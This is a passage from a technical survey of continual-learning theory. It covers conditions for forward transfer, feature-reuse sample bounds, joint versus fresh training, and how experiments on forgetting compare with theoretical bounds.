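Subtracting $r\|w_2^*\|^2$ from both sides of the inequality and dividing by $1-r=n/p$ leaves

$$\|w_1^*-w_2^*\|^2+\frac{p\sigma^2}{p-n-1}\le\|w_2^*\|^2.$$

For $p=200$, $n=50$, $\sigma^2=0.1$ and optima of norm 1, the noise term is 0.13, so task 1 helps if the squared gap between the optima is below about 0.87. The next table compares this gain with the forgetting that follows. A separate model for each task would have a risk of 0.784.

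| Squared gap | Reduction in risk on task 2 | Forgetting on task 1 | Average final risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.087 | −0.062 | 0.709 |
| 0.7 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.774 |
| 0.8 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.796 |
| 1.5 | −0.119 | 0.213 | 0.949 |

When the squared gap is between 0.65 and 0.87, learning task 1 helps with task 2, but learning task 2 then harms performance on task 1. The single final model has a lower average risk than two separate models as long as the squared gap is below about 0.74.

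If the tasks have different sample sizes, the $n$ in the condition is that of task 1. The sample size of task 2 affects how much the starting point matters but not whether it helps. With 180 or more samples for task 1, the noise term exceeds 1, and training on task 1 first harms task 2 even if both tasks have the same optimum. This is the double-descent peak near $p=n$ again.

Without noise, the condition simplifies to $\|w_1^*\|^2\le2\,\langle w_1^*,w_2^*\rangle$. If the two optima have equal length, it holds when the angle between them is at most 60 degrees. The condition fails if $w_1^*$ points in the same direction as $w_2^*$ but is more than twice as long, because training on the first task then overshoots $w_2^*$ so far that starting from zero is better.

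The same derivation works for any number of earlier tasks. The condition for task $t$ then replaces the single squared gap with a weighted average of the squared gaps between $w_t^*$ and the earlier optima, where task $k$ has weight proportional to $r^{t-1-k}$. With three earlier tasks and $r=0.75$, the weights are 0.24, 0.32 and 0.43 from oldest to newest, so one unrelated early task does limited damage if the optima of the latest tasks are close to $w_t^*$.

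### Target similarity in wide networks

An angle of 60 degrees corresponds to a similarity of ½, and Karakida and Akaho (2021), in *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, found the same critical value for networks wide enough for the kernel approximation to hold. The network trains to convergence on $N_A$ samples of task A and then on $N_B$ samples of task B, without replay. Both tasks have the same input distribution and noiseless labels. The similarity $\rho$ of their target functions is 1 if the functions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Karakida and Akaho calculate the average risk with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but their formula closely matched simulations.

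If task A has far more data than task B, the risk on task B is approximately

$$2(1-\rho)$$

times the risk from scratch. The reason is that the network has learned A's target almost perfectly, so on task B it only has to learn the difference between the two targets. The squared size of this difference is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of B's target, and without noise the risk scales with the squared size of what remains to learn. At $\rho=0.9$ the first task removes 80% of the risk, at ½ it makes no difference, and at 0 it doubles the risk.

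With less data for task A, the critical value depends on the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how readily the network learns each component of a function. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the formula gives a critical value of ½ for any sample size, in agreement with linear regression. For other kernels, Karakida and Akaho prove that the first task always does harm if

$$\rho<\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_A}}{1+\sqrt{\gamma_A}}.$$

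$\gamma_A$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures sensitivity to noise. Label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ would add $\sigma^2\gamma_A/(1-\gamma_A)$ to the risk of a network trained on A alone. For $\gamma_A=0.25$, any similarity below one third guarantees harm. This limit is always below ½, so a similarity above it does not guarantee a benefit.

Even relearning the same target can increase the risk. If task B has far more data than task A and $\rho=1$, the risk after both tasks is approximately $1/(1-\gamma_A)$ times the risk from B alone, which is always an increase. For a kernel with 20 strong components of eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 weak ones of eigenvalue 0.001, the formula gives the following risks after both tasks.

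| Samples of A | Samples of B | Relative to training on B alone | Relative to training on A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 500 | 2.6 | 0.0007 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.0007 | 2.6 |

In the second row, 20 samples are too few to determine the strong components, and the network fits the samples exactly by also giving the weak components wrong values. Training on the 500 samples of task B then corrects the strong components almost completely but the weak ones only in part. A network trained from scratch on task B would not start with these errors. In the third row, sequential learning is much better than training on the 20 new samples alone, but it still makes the model worse than it was before task B. Karakida and Akaho call this self-knowledge forgetting.

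Equal sample sizes rule out this harm when the target is the same and the labels are noiseless. Training on the second task then always lowers the risk, and by more than averaging two separately trained networks would. The risk keeps falling with further tasks of the same size. If the labels are noisy, part of the risk remains however many tasks are added. Karakida and Akaho saw similar behaviour in ordinary networks trained on images, where following a first task of 10,000 samples with much smaller ones could raise the error before it fell again.

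A similarity high enough to help the new task may not prevent forgetting on the old one. With plentiful data for both tasks, forgetting on task A is close to the squared difference between the two targets, so a similarity of 0.9 gives both strong forward transfer and severe forgetting.

In this limit, a network also cannot transfer anything between tasks that use separate outputs, because its features stay fixed and training one output leaves the others unchanged. Transfer between such tasks requires the network to learn features from data.

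### Reusing learned features

Cao, Liu and Vempala (2021), in *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations*, calculate how much shared features can reduce the number of samples needed. Each of their $m$ tasks is to predict the sign of $\langle a_i,x\rangle$ for an input $x$ with $d$ dimensions. The vectors $a_i$ all lie in one unknown subspace with $k$ dimensions, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. The labels contain no noise, and the probability that two such classifiers disagree must be roughly proportional to the angle between their vectors, as it is for Gaussian inputs, for example.

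The learner keeps a list of features. For each new task, it first looks for a combination of the existing features with an error of at most $\epsilon$ on that task. If it finds one, it stores only the weights of that combination. Otherwise it learns the task from the raw inputs and adds the resulting vector to the list. The learner keeps all old features and separate weights for each task, so it forgets nothing, but it must know at test time which weights to use.

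The algorithm needs new features about $k$ times, up to a logarithmic factor. A later task may combine many of these features, and their errors add up, so the learner has to learn each one to an error of about $\epsilon/\sqrt k$. That takes about $d\sqrt k/\epsilon$ samples per feature. Over all tasks, the total is of order

$$\frac{dk^{1.5}}{\epsilon}+\frac{km}{\epsilon},$$

compared with $dm/\epsilon$ for learning every task from scratch. The table ignores constants and logarithms and uses $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$.

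| | Samples |
|---|---|
| One task from scratch | 100,000 |
| One task that adds a feature | 316,000 |
| One task that uses existing features | 1,000 |
| 20 tasks from scratch | 2 million |
| 20 tasks in sequence | 3.2 million |
| 100 tasks from scratch | 10 million |
| 100 tasks in sequence | 3.3 million |

Once there are about 32 tasks, sequential learning needs no more samples in total than learning each task from scratch. This does not guarantee that each task does at least as well with the same data. If every task came with 100,000 samples, enough to learn it from scratch, the first features could be too inaccurate for later tasks to use.

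Cao and colleagues also prove that this total is the best possible, up to logarithms, for any sequential learner that treats its single-task learner as a black box. As $m$ grows, the average number of samples per task falls towards $k/\epsilon$. This fits a result by Jonathan Baxter that Benavides-Prado and Riddle use in their theory of transfer. In Baxter's result, the number of samples needed per task falls as the number of tasks grows, provided the learner's capacity grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

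Real tasks rarely share a small set of features exactly. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Provable and Efficient Continual Representation Learning*, include a penalty for features that do not fit. Their learner freezes the features of earlier tasks and trains some additional features and an output layer for the new one. Let $R^*$ be the lowest risk that the full network could reach on the new task. The mismatch $M$ is the increase in this minimum when the learner has to keep the frozen features. For losses between 0 and 1, the risk on the new task is at most

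$$R^*+M+\sqrt{\frac{(R^*+M)\,C}{n}}+\frac Cn,$$

where $C$ is roughly the number of parameters that the learner still has to train. The frozen parameters do not count, however many samples it took to learn them.

Suppose a network computes 20 features from 100 inputs. Learning from scratch then means training 2,020 parameters, including the output layer. If the network already has 18 of the features, only 220 parameters remain to be trained. With $n=10{,}000$, $R^*=0$ and no mismatch, the bound is 0.022 instead of 0.202, ignoring constants and logarithms. Reusing the features gives a lower bound than learning from scratch as long as the mismatch is below about 0.13. With ten times the data, this limit falls to 0.013, because more samples reduce the bound for learning from scratch but not the mismatch. Since both numbers are upper bounds, the comparison indicates when old features should help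 but does not prove that they do.

Over a sequence, each task builds on features that earlier tasks learned from limited data, so errors can accumulate. Li and colleagues control this with a diversity condition, under which the loss on a new task caused by errors in the old features is at most the average of the corresponding losses on earlier tasks, plus a constant $\epsilon_0$. Diverse early tasks make this plausible, because features that work for many different tasks are more likely to work for the next one. If $s$ is the sampling error from learning one task's additional features and output layer, their bound on the total excess risk over $T$ tasks is the total mismatch plus $T^2(s+\epsilon_0)$. The bound on the average per task therefore grows in proportion to $T$, whereas for learning from scratch it does not depend on $T$.

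The diversity condition implies a much better result. Let $a_t$ be the limit on task $t$'s loss from finite data, so that $a_t$ is $s+\epsilon_0$ plus the average of $a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}$. Adding task $t$ then raises the running average by exactly $(s+\epsilon_0)/t$. After $T$ tasks the average is

$$(s+\epsilon_0)\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1T\Big),$$

which for 100 tasks is 5.2 times $s+\epsilon_0$ instead of 100 times. In the example with 220 and 2,020 parameters, where sampling errors are proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, the sequential guarantee is better than the one for learning from scratch for up to 11 tasks instead of 3. Both figures assume no mismatch and $\epsilon_0=0$.

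Li and colleagues recommend starting with diverse tasks that have plenty of data, and their experiments support this. They divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of 125 to 2,500 training samples each. Training on the largest tasks first gave better results on the small tasks than training a separate network for each, while training on the smallest first gave worse results on the large tasks than separate training did. Li and colleagues suggest that the small tasks had used up too many of the network's free parameters. A small first dataset also does harm in Karakida and Akaho's theory, but all the parameters there remain free to change, so the harm comes from a bad starting point.

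### A head start against a lasting gap

All the results so far compare models at the end of training. Lanzillota and colleagues instead average a model's risk over all the training steps of a task, so the speed of learning also matters. They define transfer efficiency as this average for a learner that starts afresh minus the average for a joint learner. A positive value means that earlier tasks help.

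Their joint learner starts from its previous parameters, but it also replays all the data from earlier tasks, with no limit on storage. Both learners make the same number of updates with the same batch size, so the comparison is fair in computation but not in memory. A positive transfer efficiency therefore does not show that a learner without old data would do as well.

Suppose that each learner's risk settles at a final level if training continues long enough. Let $G$ be the joint learner's final level minus that of the fresh learner. Let $\delta$ be the average amount by which a learner's risk exceeds its own final level during the task. Transfer efficiency is then exactly

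$$-G+\big(\delta_{\text{fresh}}-\delta_{\text{joint}}\big).$$

For quadratic losses, $G$ is the joint gap plus a term for the extra gradient noise from mixing tasks. This second term is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

The head start loses its value over a long task, because both values of $\delta$ shrink as the number of steps $N$ grows, while $G$ stays the same. If $G$ is positive, the joint learner's advantage disappears at

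$$N=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fresh}}-\Delta_{\text{joint}}}{G},$$

where $\Delta=N\delta$ is the total over the task instead of the average. Suppose the fresh model starts 1 above its final level, the joint learner starts 0.2 above its own, and both amounts shrink by 1% per step. Over a long task they add up to 100 and 20. With $G=0.02$, the break-even length is $80/0.02=4{,}000$ steps.

The break-even length is shorter if we compare the models' risk at the end of the task instead of their average risk during it. In this example, the fresh model has the lower risk after about 370 steps, but the joint learner has the better average for roughly another 3,600 steps, only because of its early lead. The longer break-even length is relevant for a system that has to work while it learns, and the shorter one for a system that goes into use after training.

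### How drift affects the comparison

Faster drift increases the joint gap, which seems to favour starting afresh. But a fixed starting point also gets further from the current task. Take a model with one parameter and curvature $h$, trained at a small learning rate $\eta$, and let the task solutions follow a random walk that begins at the fresh starting point. If each step of the walk has variance $v^2$, the solution of task $k$ is at an expected squared distance of $kv^2$ from that point. For large $k$ and long tasks,

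$$G\approx\frac{hkv^2}{6},\qquad\Delta_{\text{fresh}}\approx\frac{kv^2}{4\eta}.$$

The joint learner's own $\Delta$ is negligible in comparison, so the break-even length is approximately $3/(2\eta h)$. Both $k$ and $v$ cancel, so with $\eta h=0.001$ it is 1,500 steps however fast the solutions move. Lanzillota and colleagues also find that the break-even length does not depend on the size of the drift. If the solutions instead move steadily in one direction, $G$ is about $hk^2v^2/8$ and $\Delta_{\text{fresh}}$ is about $k^2v^2/(4\eta)$, which gives a break-even length of $2/(\eta h)$, or 2,000 steps.

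Plain sequential training has neither disadvantage in this example. It trains only on the current task, so it has no joint gap and converges to the same solution as a fresh model. It also starts one step of the walk away from that solution. At task 100, the expected squared starting distance is $v^2$ for the sequential learner and $100v^2$ for the fresh one. Every training step shrinks both distances by the same factor, so the sequential learner has the lower expected risk after any number of steps. For quadratic losses with the same curvature in every direction, plain sequential training is no worse after the same number of steps if and only if the old model is at least as close to the new solution as the fresh starting point is. The condition for linear regression is the same test, applied to models that fit their data exactly.

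Replay can still speed up adaptation when tasks are short. Lanzillota and colleagues analyse a learner that keeps its parameters and trains on the latest $W$ tasks, so $W=1$ is plain sequential training. For a random walk, their formula gives the following best values of $W$.

| Steps per task | Best number of recent tasks to train on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 173 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 |

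With one step per task, the learner can't keep up with each new solution, and data from many similar tasks give it a steadier direction. With 1,000 steps, it can reach the current solution, and old data only hinder it. Using all past data is best if the tasks stay within a fixed region, while using only the current task's data is best if they move steadily in one direction.

The analysis assumes that training on a task leads to the same distribution of models from any starting point, so plain sequential training has no lasting disadvantage by definition. The overparameterised models above violate this assumption because they still depend on their starting point at convergence. Lanzillota and colleagues left experiments with plain sequential training to future work.

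### Choosing on held-out data

Most of these conditions depend on quantities that a learner cannot observe, such as the distance between two optima. A learner can avoid these conditions by setting aside $m$ samples of the new task, training both $w_t$ and $v_t$ on the rest, and keeping the model with the lower average loss on the held-out samples. Cao and colleagues' algorithm already uses part of this idea, since it tries the old features first and learns from the raw inputs only if those features fail.

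Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and one of the models has a risk that is higher by $g$. On each held-out sample, the difference between the two losses lies between −1 and 1, and its expected value is $g$. The learner chooses the worse model only if the average difference falls short of its expected value by at least $g$. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has a probability of at most $e^{-mg^2/2}$. If $g$ is larger than $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/m}$, that probability is below $\delta$, and if $g$ is smaller, a wrong choice costs at most that amount. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen model $\hat w$ therefore satisfies

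$$R_t(\hat w)\le\min\{R_t(w_t),R_t(v_t)\}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}m}.$$

With $m=1{,}000$ held-out samples and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.077. The average increase in risk from choosing the wrong model is much smaller. If the two models' risks differ by $g$, this increase is at most $g\,e^{-mg^2/2}$, which peaks at about 0.019 when $g=1/\sqrt m$.

Under a more cautious rule, the learner keeps the fresh model unless the sequential one leads by more than 0.077 on the held-out samples. With 95% probability, its choice is then no worse than the fresh model. This guarantee needs no assumption about how the tasks are related, but the learner will often reject a sequential model that is better by only a few percentage points. Over 100 tasks, keeping the total failure probability at 5% requires a lead of 0.123 on each task.

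The method takes two training runs per task, and neither model can train on the held-out samples. The guarantee therefore compares the chosen model with a fresh model trained on fewer samples. In the regression example with 200 parameters and no noise, holding out 10 of the 50 samples raises the risk of learning from scratch from 0.75 to 0.80, and 10 samples are far too few for a reliable choice. Old tasks tend to help most when new samples are scarce, which is also when the learner has the fewest to spare. The learner could retrain the chosen model on all the samples, but the guarantee would not cover the retrained model.

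The held-out samples all come from the new task, so they don't measure error on the old ones. In the table of invented error rates, the sequential model errs on 12% of task 2 and 25% of task 1. A fresh model that errs on 11% of task 2 could be selected instead, even if it only guesses on task 1. A learner that keeps only the selected model would then have lost everything it learned about task 1. The learner could prevent this by keeping both models if it knows at test time which task each input comes from. Otherwise, it needs stored samples of task 1 that neither model has trained on.

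## What experiments say about the bounds

Some experiments compute a bound and compare it with the risk on test data. Others only check a trend, such as whether forgetting falls when the bound predicts it will. A matching trend is weaker evidence, because a bound can correctly predict the direction of a change and still be far too large to guarantee anything.

### How close the PAC-Bayes bound comes

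Friedman and Meir computed their PAC-Bayes bound on old-task risk for networks trained on 100 tasks in a row. Each task had 2,000 samples with ten Gaussian features, and the label depended on which side of a line the first two features fell. In the "similar" sequence, all the lines lay within 10 degrees of one direction. In the "gradual" sequence, the line kept turning the same way, by at most 10 degrees per task. In the "orthogonal" sequence, it turned by 90 degrees halfway through. The tasks shared a hidden layer of 64 neurons but had separate output layers, so the network needed the task's identity at test time.

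They also trained convolutional networks on two sequences of 80 tasks with handwritten digits. In one, each task shuffled the pixels in its own way. In the other, each task split the ten digits at random into two groups of five, and the network predicted which group a digit belonged to. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent.

| Sequence | Old-task risk | Bound | Forgetting | Bound |
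|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 3.2 | 5.3 | −11.5 | −9.4 |
| Gradual | 2.8 | 4.8 | −10.6 | −8.6 |
| Orthogonal | 10.2 | 12.0 | −7.4 | −5.6 |
| Permuted digits | 21.2 | 22.8 | −6.9 | −5.2 |
| Split digits | 18.4 | 21.9 | −10.2 | −6.8 |

The bound is between 1.6 and 3.5 percentage points above the measured risk, and far below the error rate of random guessing. No capacity bound is nearly this tight for a network.

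A continual learner could not have computed these bounds, because Friedman and Meir estimated the disagreement term from test sets for all the old tasks. They point out that measuring forgetting requires the same data, but anyone who has those data can measure the old-task risk directly. With 1,000 test examples for each of 99 old tasks, Hoeffding's inequality would give a 95% margin of 0.4 percentage points, about a fifth of the margin in the synthetic experiments.

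The test data also explain much of the tightness. Suppose the models in the previous posterior $Q_{T-1}$ all have nearly the same risks, and write $B(Q)$ for the average risk of $Q$ on the old tasks. The bound is then approximately

$$B(Q_{T-1})+\big(\hat R_T(Q_T)-\hat R_T(Q_{T-1})\big)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_T\|Q_{T-1})}{\lambda}.$$

The first term is the old-task risk, measured on test data just before the last update. That measurement already includes any forgetting over the first 99 tasks, so the bound only has to cover the effect of task 100.

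The bound is as tight for the orthogonal sequence as for the similar one because, by the end of the orthogonal sequence, each new task again resembles the one before it. At the switch after task 50, the bound on forgetting rose abruptly because both the KL divergence and the disagreement term increased. A sequence in which every task differed sharply from the one before would be a harder test.

Forgetting was negative in all five sequences. Friedman and Meir attribute this to the shared layers, which improved as the network learned more tasks. In the similar sequence, the figures imply that the average risk just after learning a task was $3.2+11.5=14.7$%. This is inconsistent with the paper's test loss of 2.0%, which is defined as the same average.

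A two-point gap between a bound and the risk matters more when the risk is small. Friedman and Meir also computed a discounted old-task risk, in which each task counts 5% less than the one after it, reducing the total weight to about a fifth of what it was. For the similar sequence, the discounted risk was 0.4% and its bound was 2.1%. Discounted forgetting was −0.4%, but its bound was +1.3%, so the bound no longer showed that later training had helped.

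The bound applies to any posterior, and it was about as tight for networks trained without the KL penalty as for those trained with it. The penalty reduced old-task risk by at most about two points in the synthetic sequences and made no clear difference on the digits. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the bound than about the training method derived from it.

For cumulative loss, Friedman and Meir report informative bounds on image problems and tight oracle bounds for Gibbs posteriors on linear regression tasks. The oracle bounds depend on the unknown task distributions, so a learner could not compute them.

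*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* reports that its bounds closely follow the true generalisation error of deep networks on real datasets. The bounds cover data pooled from old and new tasks, so when few of the samples come from old tasks, this match is little evidence about forgetting.

### Learning rate, training time and sample size

The stability bounds depend on the largest slope and curvature of the loss, which are hard to determine for a real network. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested the trends the bounds predict. They divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with three random seeds per setting. They varied the number of passes through each training set from 10 to 100, the initial learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1, and the number of samples per task from 500 to 4,500.

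Several of the bounds' predictions held. Both decaying learning rates generally gave smaller generalisation gaps and less forgetting than a constant rate. Forgetting was usually lowest with the smallest initial rate and the fewest passes. More samples per task reduced the generalisation gap, both just after learning a task and at the end of the sequence. A second set of experiments, which trained a deeper network (ResNet-18) on 20 tasks from the MiniImageNet dataset, showed similar trends overall.

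Zheng and colleagues kept the number of updates per task at 3,550 when they varied the sample size, so training drew each sample nine times as often with 500 samples as with 4,500. This is a fair test of the stability argument, in which a sample's influence depends on how often training draws it, but it does not test the bound's size. At a constant learning rate, only the cap $N/n$ applies to a network, and it is 7.1 with 500 samples and 0.79 with 4,500.

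Less forgetting did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Cutting the number of passes or the initial learning rate sometimes reduced both forgetting and accuracy, because the network also learned less about each new task.

The gradient alignment term matched the theory less well. Zheng and colleagues estimated it from up to 256 training examples per old task, stored only for this measurement. At a constant learning rate, the total alignment was large and positive, especially for the earliest tasks. The constant rate generally caused the most forgetting, even though positive alignment by itself would have reduced the old training losses. The curvature of the loss must have outweighed the alignment, as it can when steps are large.

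Under per-task decay, the alignment was much smaller but still clearly different from the change in the old training losses. The two were close only under continuous decay, when the network hardly forgot anything, so measured alignment was least useful when forgetting was greatest.

Controlling the alignment still helped when the learning rate was constant or decayed per task. Gradient Episodic Memory, which prevents updates from opposing the gradients on stored examples, had the highest accuracy and the least forgetting in both cases, with a larger lead at the constant rate. Under continuous decay, it did no better than plain training or a variant that reduces computation by combining all the old tasks into one constraint. All three methods forgot almost nothing and had similarly low accuracy.

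Cao and colleagues found that forgetting increased with the amount of data per task. They trained a fully connected network on six tasks, with a single pass through each and no replay. The table shows averages over five seeds, with forgetting in percentage points of accuracy.

| Samples per task | Accuracy, permuted digits | Forgetting, permuted digits | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Forgetting, CIFAR-100 |
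|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 72.5% | −3.0 | 44.4% | 18.0 |
| 2,500 | 68.7% | 7.3 | 42.5% | 24.8 |
| 5,000 | 57.9% | 15.6 | 39.5% | 25.3 |

In a single pass, more samples also mean more updates. With batches of 128, the network makes about 12 updates per task with 1,500 samples and 40 with 5,000. Forgetting rose when the number of updates grew with the data. Zheng and colleagues held the number of updates fixed and found that extra data reduced the generalisation gap, so the two results do not conflict.

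Forgetting accounts for almost all of the lost accuracy. If forgetting is averaged over the five old tasks, as is usual, the figures for permuted digits imply an average accuracy just after learning of 70.0%, 74.8% and 70.9%. Surprisingly, the network learned each new task hardly better from 5,000 samples than from 1,500. The paper gives only means for these runs, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

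Cao and colleagues consider the result consistent with the noise terms in their bounds. But other terms in their bound for strongly convex losses shrink with more data, so that bound could also have been consistent with the opposite result. They also suggest a more direct explanation, that extra updates move the model further from its old solutions.

### Task similarity and task order

In 2021, Ramasesh and colleagues found in experiments that forgetting peaked when tasks were moderately similar. The same year, Sebastian Lee, Sebastian Goldt and Andrew Saxe derived this peak for a network that learns to imitate two other networks in turn, when the two tasks depend on similar features.

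Later experiments have not always found a peak in forgetting. When Lin and colleagues trained a network on two digit tasks, forgetting fell as the tasks became more similar. Cao and colleagues varied how much the last task differed from the first, using 2,500 samples per task. On permuted digits, they changed the share of pixel positions reshuffled relative to the first task, and on CIFAR-100, they changed the share of classes absent from the first task.

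| Difference from the first task | Forgetting, permuted digits | Forgetting, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.6 | 22.4 |
| 40% | 4.5 | 23.7 |
| 100% | 5.5 | 26.5 |

Forgetting rises across all three levels, although testing only three could easily miss a peak. On permuted digits, more than four fifths of the increase occurs by the 40% level.

The linear theory allows both patterns, with a peak when only the inputs differ between tasks and a steady rise when only the right answers differ. An experiment that changes "similarity" may be changing either or both.

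Friedman and Meir's synthetic tasks differ only in the correct output for each input, so any distance between the tasks' input distributions is zero. Yet the final risk on old tasks was more than three times as high in the orthogonal sequence as in the similar one.

The evidence on task order is also mixed. Cao and colleagues trained on six tasks, two of which used the same pixel permutation or the same classes, but different images. Average accuracy was higher when these two matching tasks were kept together. Moving the second from position 2 to position 6 lowered it from 75.4% to 73.6% on permuted digits and from 23.6% to 21.7% on CIFAR-100.

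Their bound can be lower for either arrangement, depending on its propagation factor. Lin and colleagues' exact formula for linear regression gives a lower average final risk when the last task is close to the others. It therefore predicts that putting the second matching task last would reduce this risk, which disagrees with the experiment. The observed differences are less than two percentage points, and the paper does not report how much they vary between seeds.

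### Joint training and starting afresh

Lanzillota and colleagues compared their joint learner, which replays all past data, with a fresh learner. They measured the joint learner's gain in accuracy, averaged over the training steps of each task. The first benchmark, CLEAR, consists of photographs from 2004 to 2014, divided chronologically into ten tasks. Both learners use ResNet-18.

| Steps per task | Fresh learner | Joint learner | Advantage of joint learner | Its lead at the end of training |
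|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.465 | 0.681 | +0.216 | +0.066 |
| 6,000 | 0.562 | 0.713 | +0.151 | +0.011 |
| 9,000 | 0.610 | 0.720 | +0.11 | +0.003 |
| 12,000 | 0.641 | 0.732 | +0.10 | +0.0006 |

The last advantage is the reported figure, although the two accuracies differ by only 0.091. With 12,000 steps per task, the learners reach the same final accuracy to within experimental error. The remaining advantage comes entirely from the joint learner's head start.

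This advantage shrinks as tasks get longer, as the theory predicts. Lanzillota and colleagues say that it falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, but their figures show a slower decline. Quadrupling the number of steps reduced the advantage from 0.216 to about 0.10, whereas inverse proportion would have reduced it to 0.054.

The likely reason is the training schedule. Inverse proportion requires the total shortfall from final accuracy, summed over all steps of a task, to level off, so that longer training only spreads it over more steps. Here the learning rate falls gradually to zero over the whole task, however long the task is, so learning takes longer on longer tasks. For the fresh learner, the average shortfall per step was 0.227 at 3,000 steps and 0.148 at 12,000, so the total rose from 681 to 1,776.

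Lanzillota and colleagues ran a more controlled test on two variants of CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. In one, each task shuffled the pixels in a central square of 16, 24 or 32 pixels per side. In the other, each task gave wrong labels to 10%, 30% or 50% of the training images. Shuffling a larger square or mislabelling more images lowered the joint learner's advantage at every task length, as expected if these changes mainly increase the joint gap. They found that a curve inversely proportional to task length fitted the results well.

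The joint gap was larger with wrong labels than with shuffled pixels. This fits the theory, because wrong labels can give the same image different labels in different tasks, whereas shuffled pixels can indicate which task an image belongs to. However, the test images kept their correct labels, so the experiment measured accuracy on a different distribution from the one that produced the training labels, and the measured gap is not exactly the joint gap of the training tasks.

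On five unrelated datasets (cars, aircraft, textures, food and pets), the joint learner did slightly worse than the fresh learner, with an average accuracy of 0.430 compared with 0.470 at 3,000 steps per task. Each dataset had 30 classes, and all five shared the same 30 outputs, so one output had to stand for a car model, a type of aircraft and a dish, among other things. A large enough network could avoid any conflict by first recognising the kind of picture. The lower accuracy therefore reflects what this network learned in the time available, and does not show that the tasks are incompatible.

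The largest deficit came from ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as closing a drawer or opening a window. Averaged over training, the joint learner succeeded in 27.4% of attempts, 24 percentage points below the fresh learner's 51.4%. Neither this benchmark nor the five datasets shows the predicted switch from an advantage to a disadvantage as tasks get longer. The joint learner was already behind at the shortest length tested, except on CLEAR, where it stayed ahead throughout.

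Conflict between the robot tasks may explain only part of the deficit. The joint learner received the task's identity as an input, so a sufficiently large network could have learned a separate behaviour for each task. Both learners made 500 updates per round of training, but the joint learner divided them among all the tasks introduced so far. Soon after the tenth task began, only about a tenth of the joint learner's training data came from that task, while the fresh learner trained only on that task.
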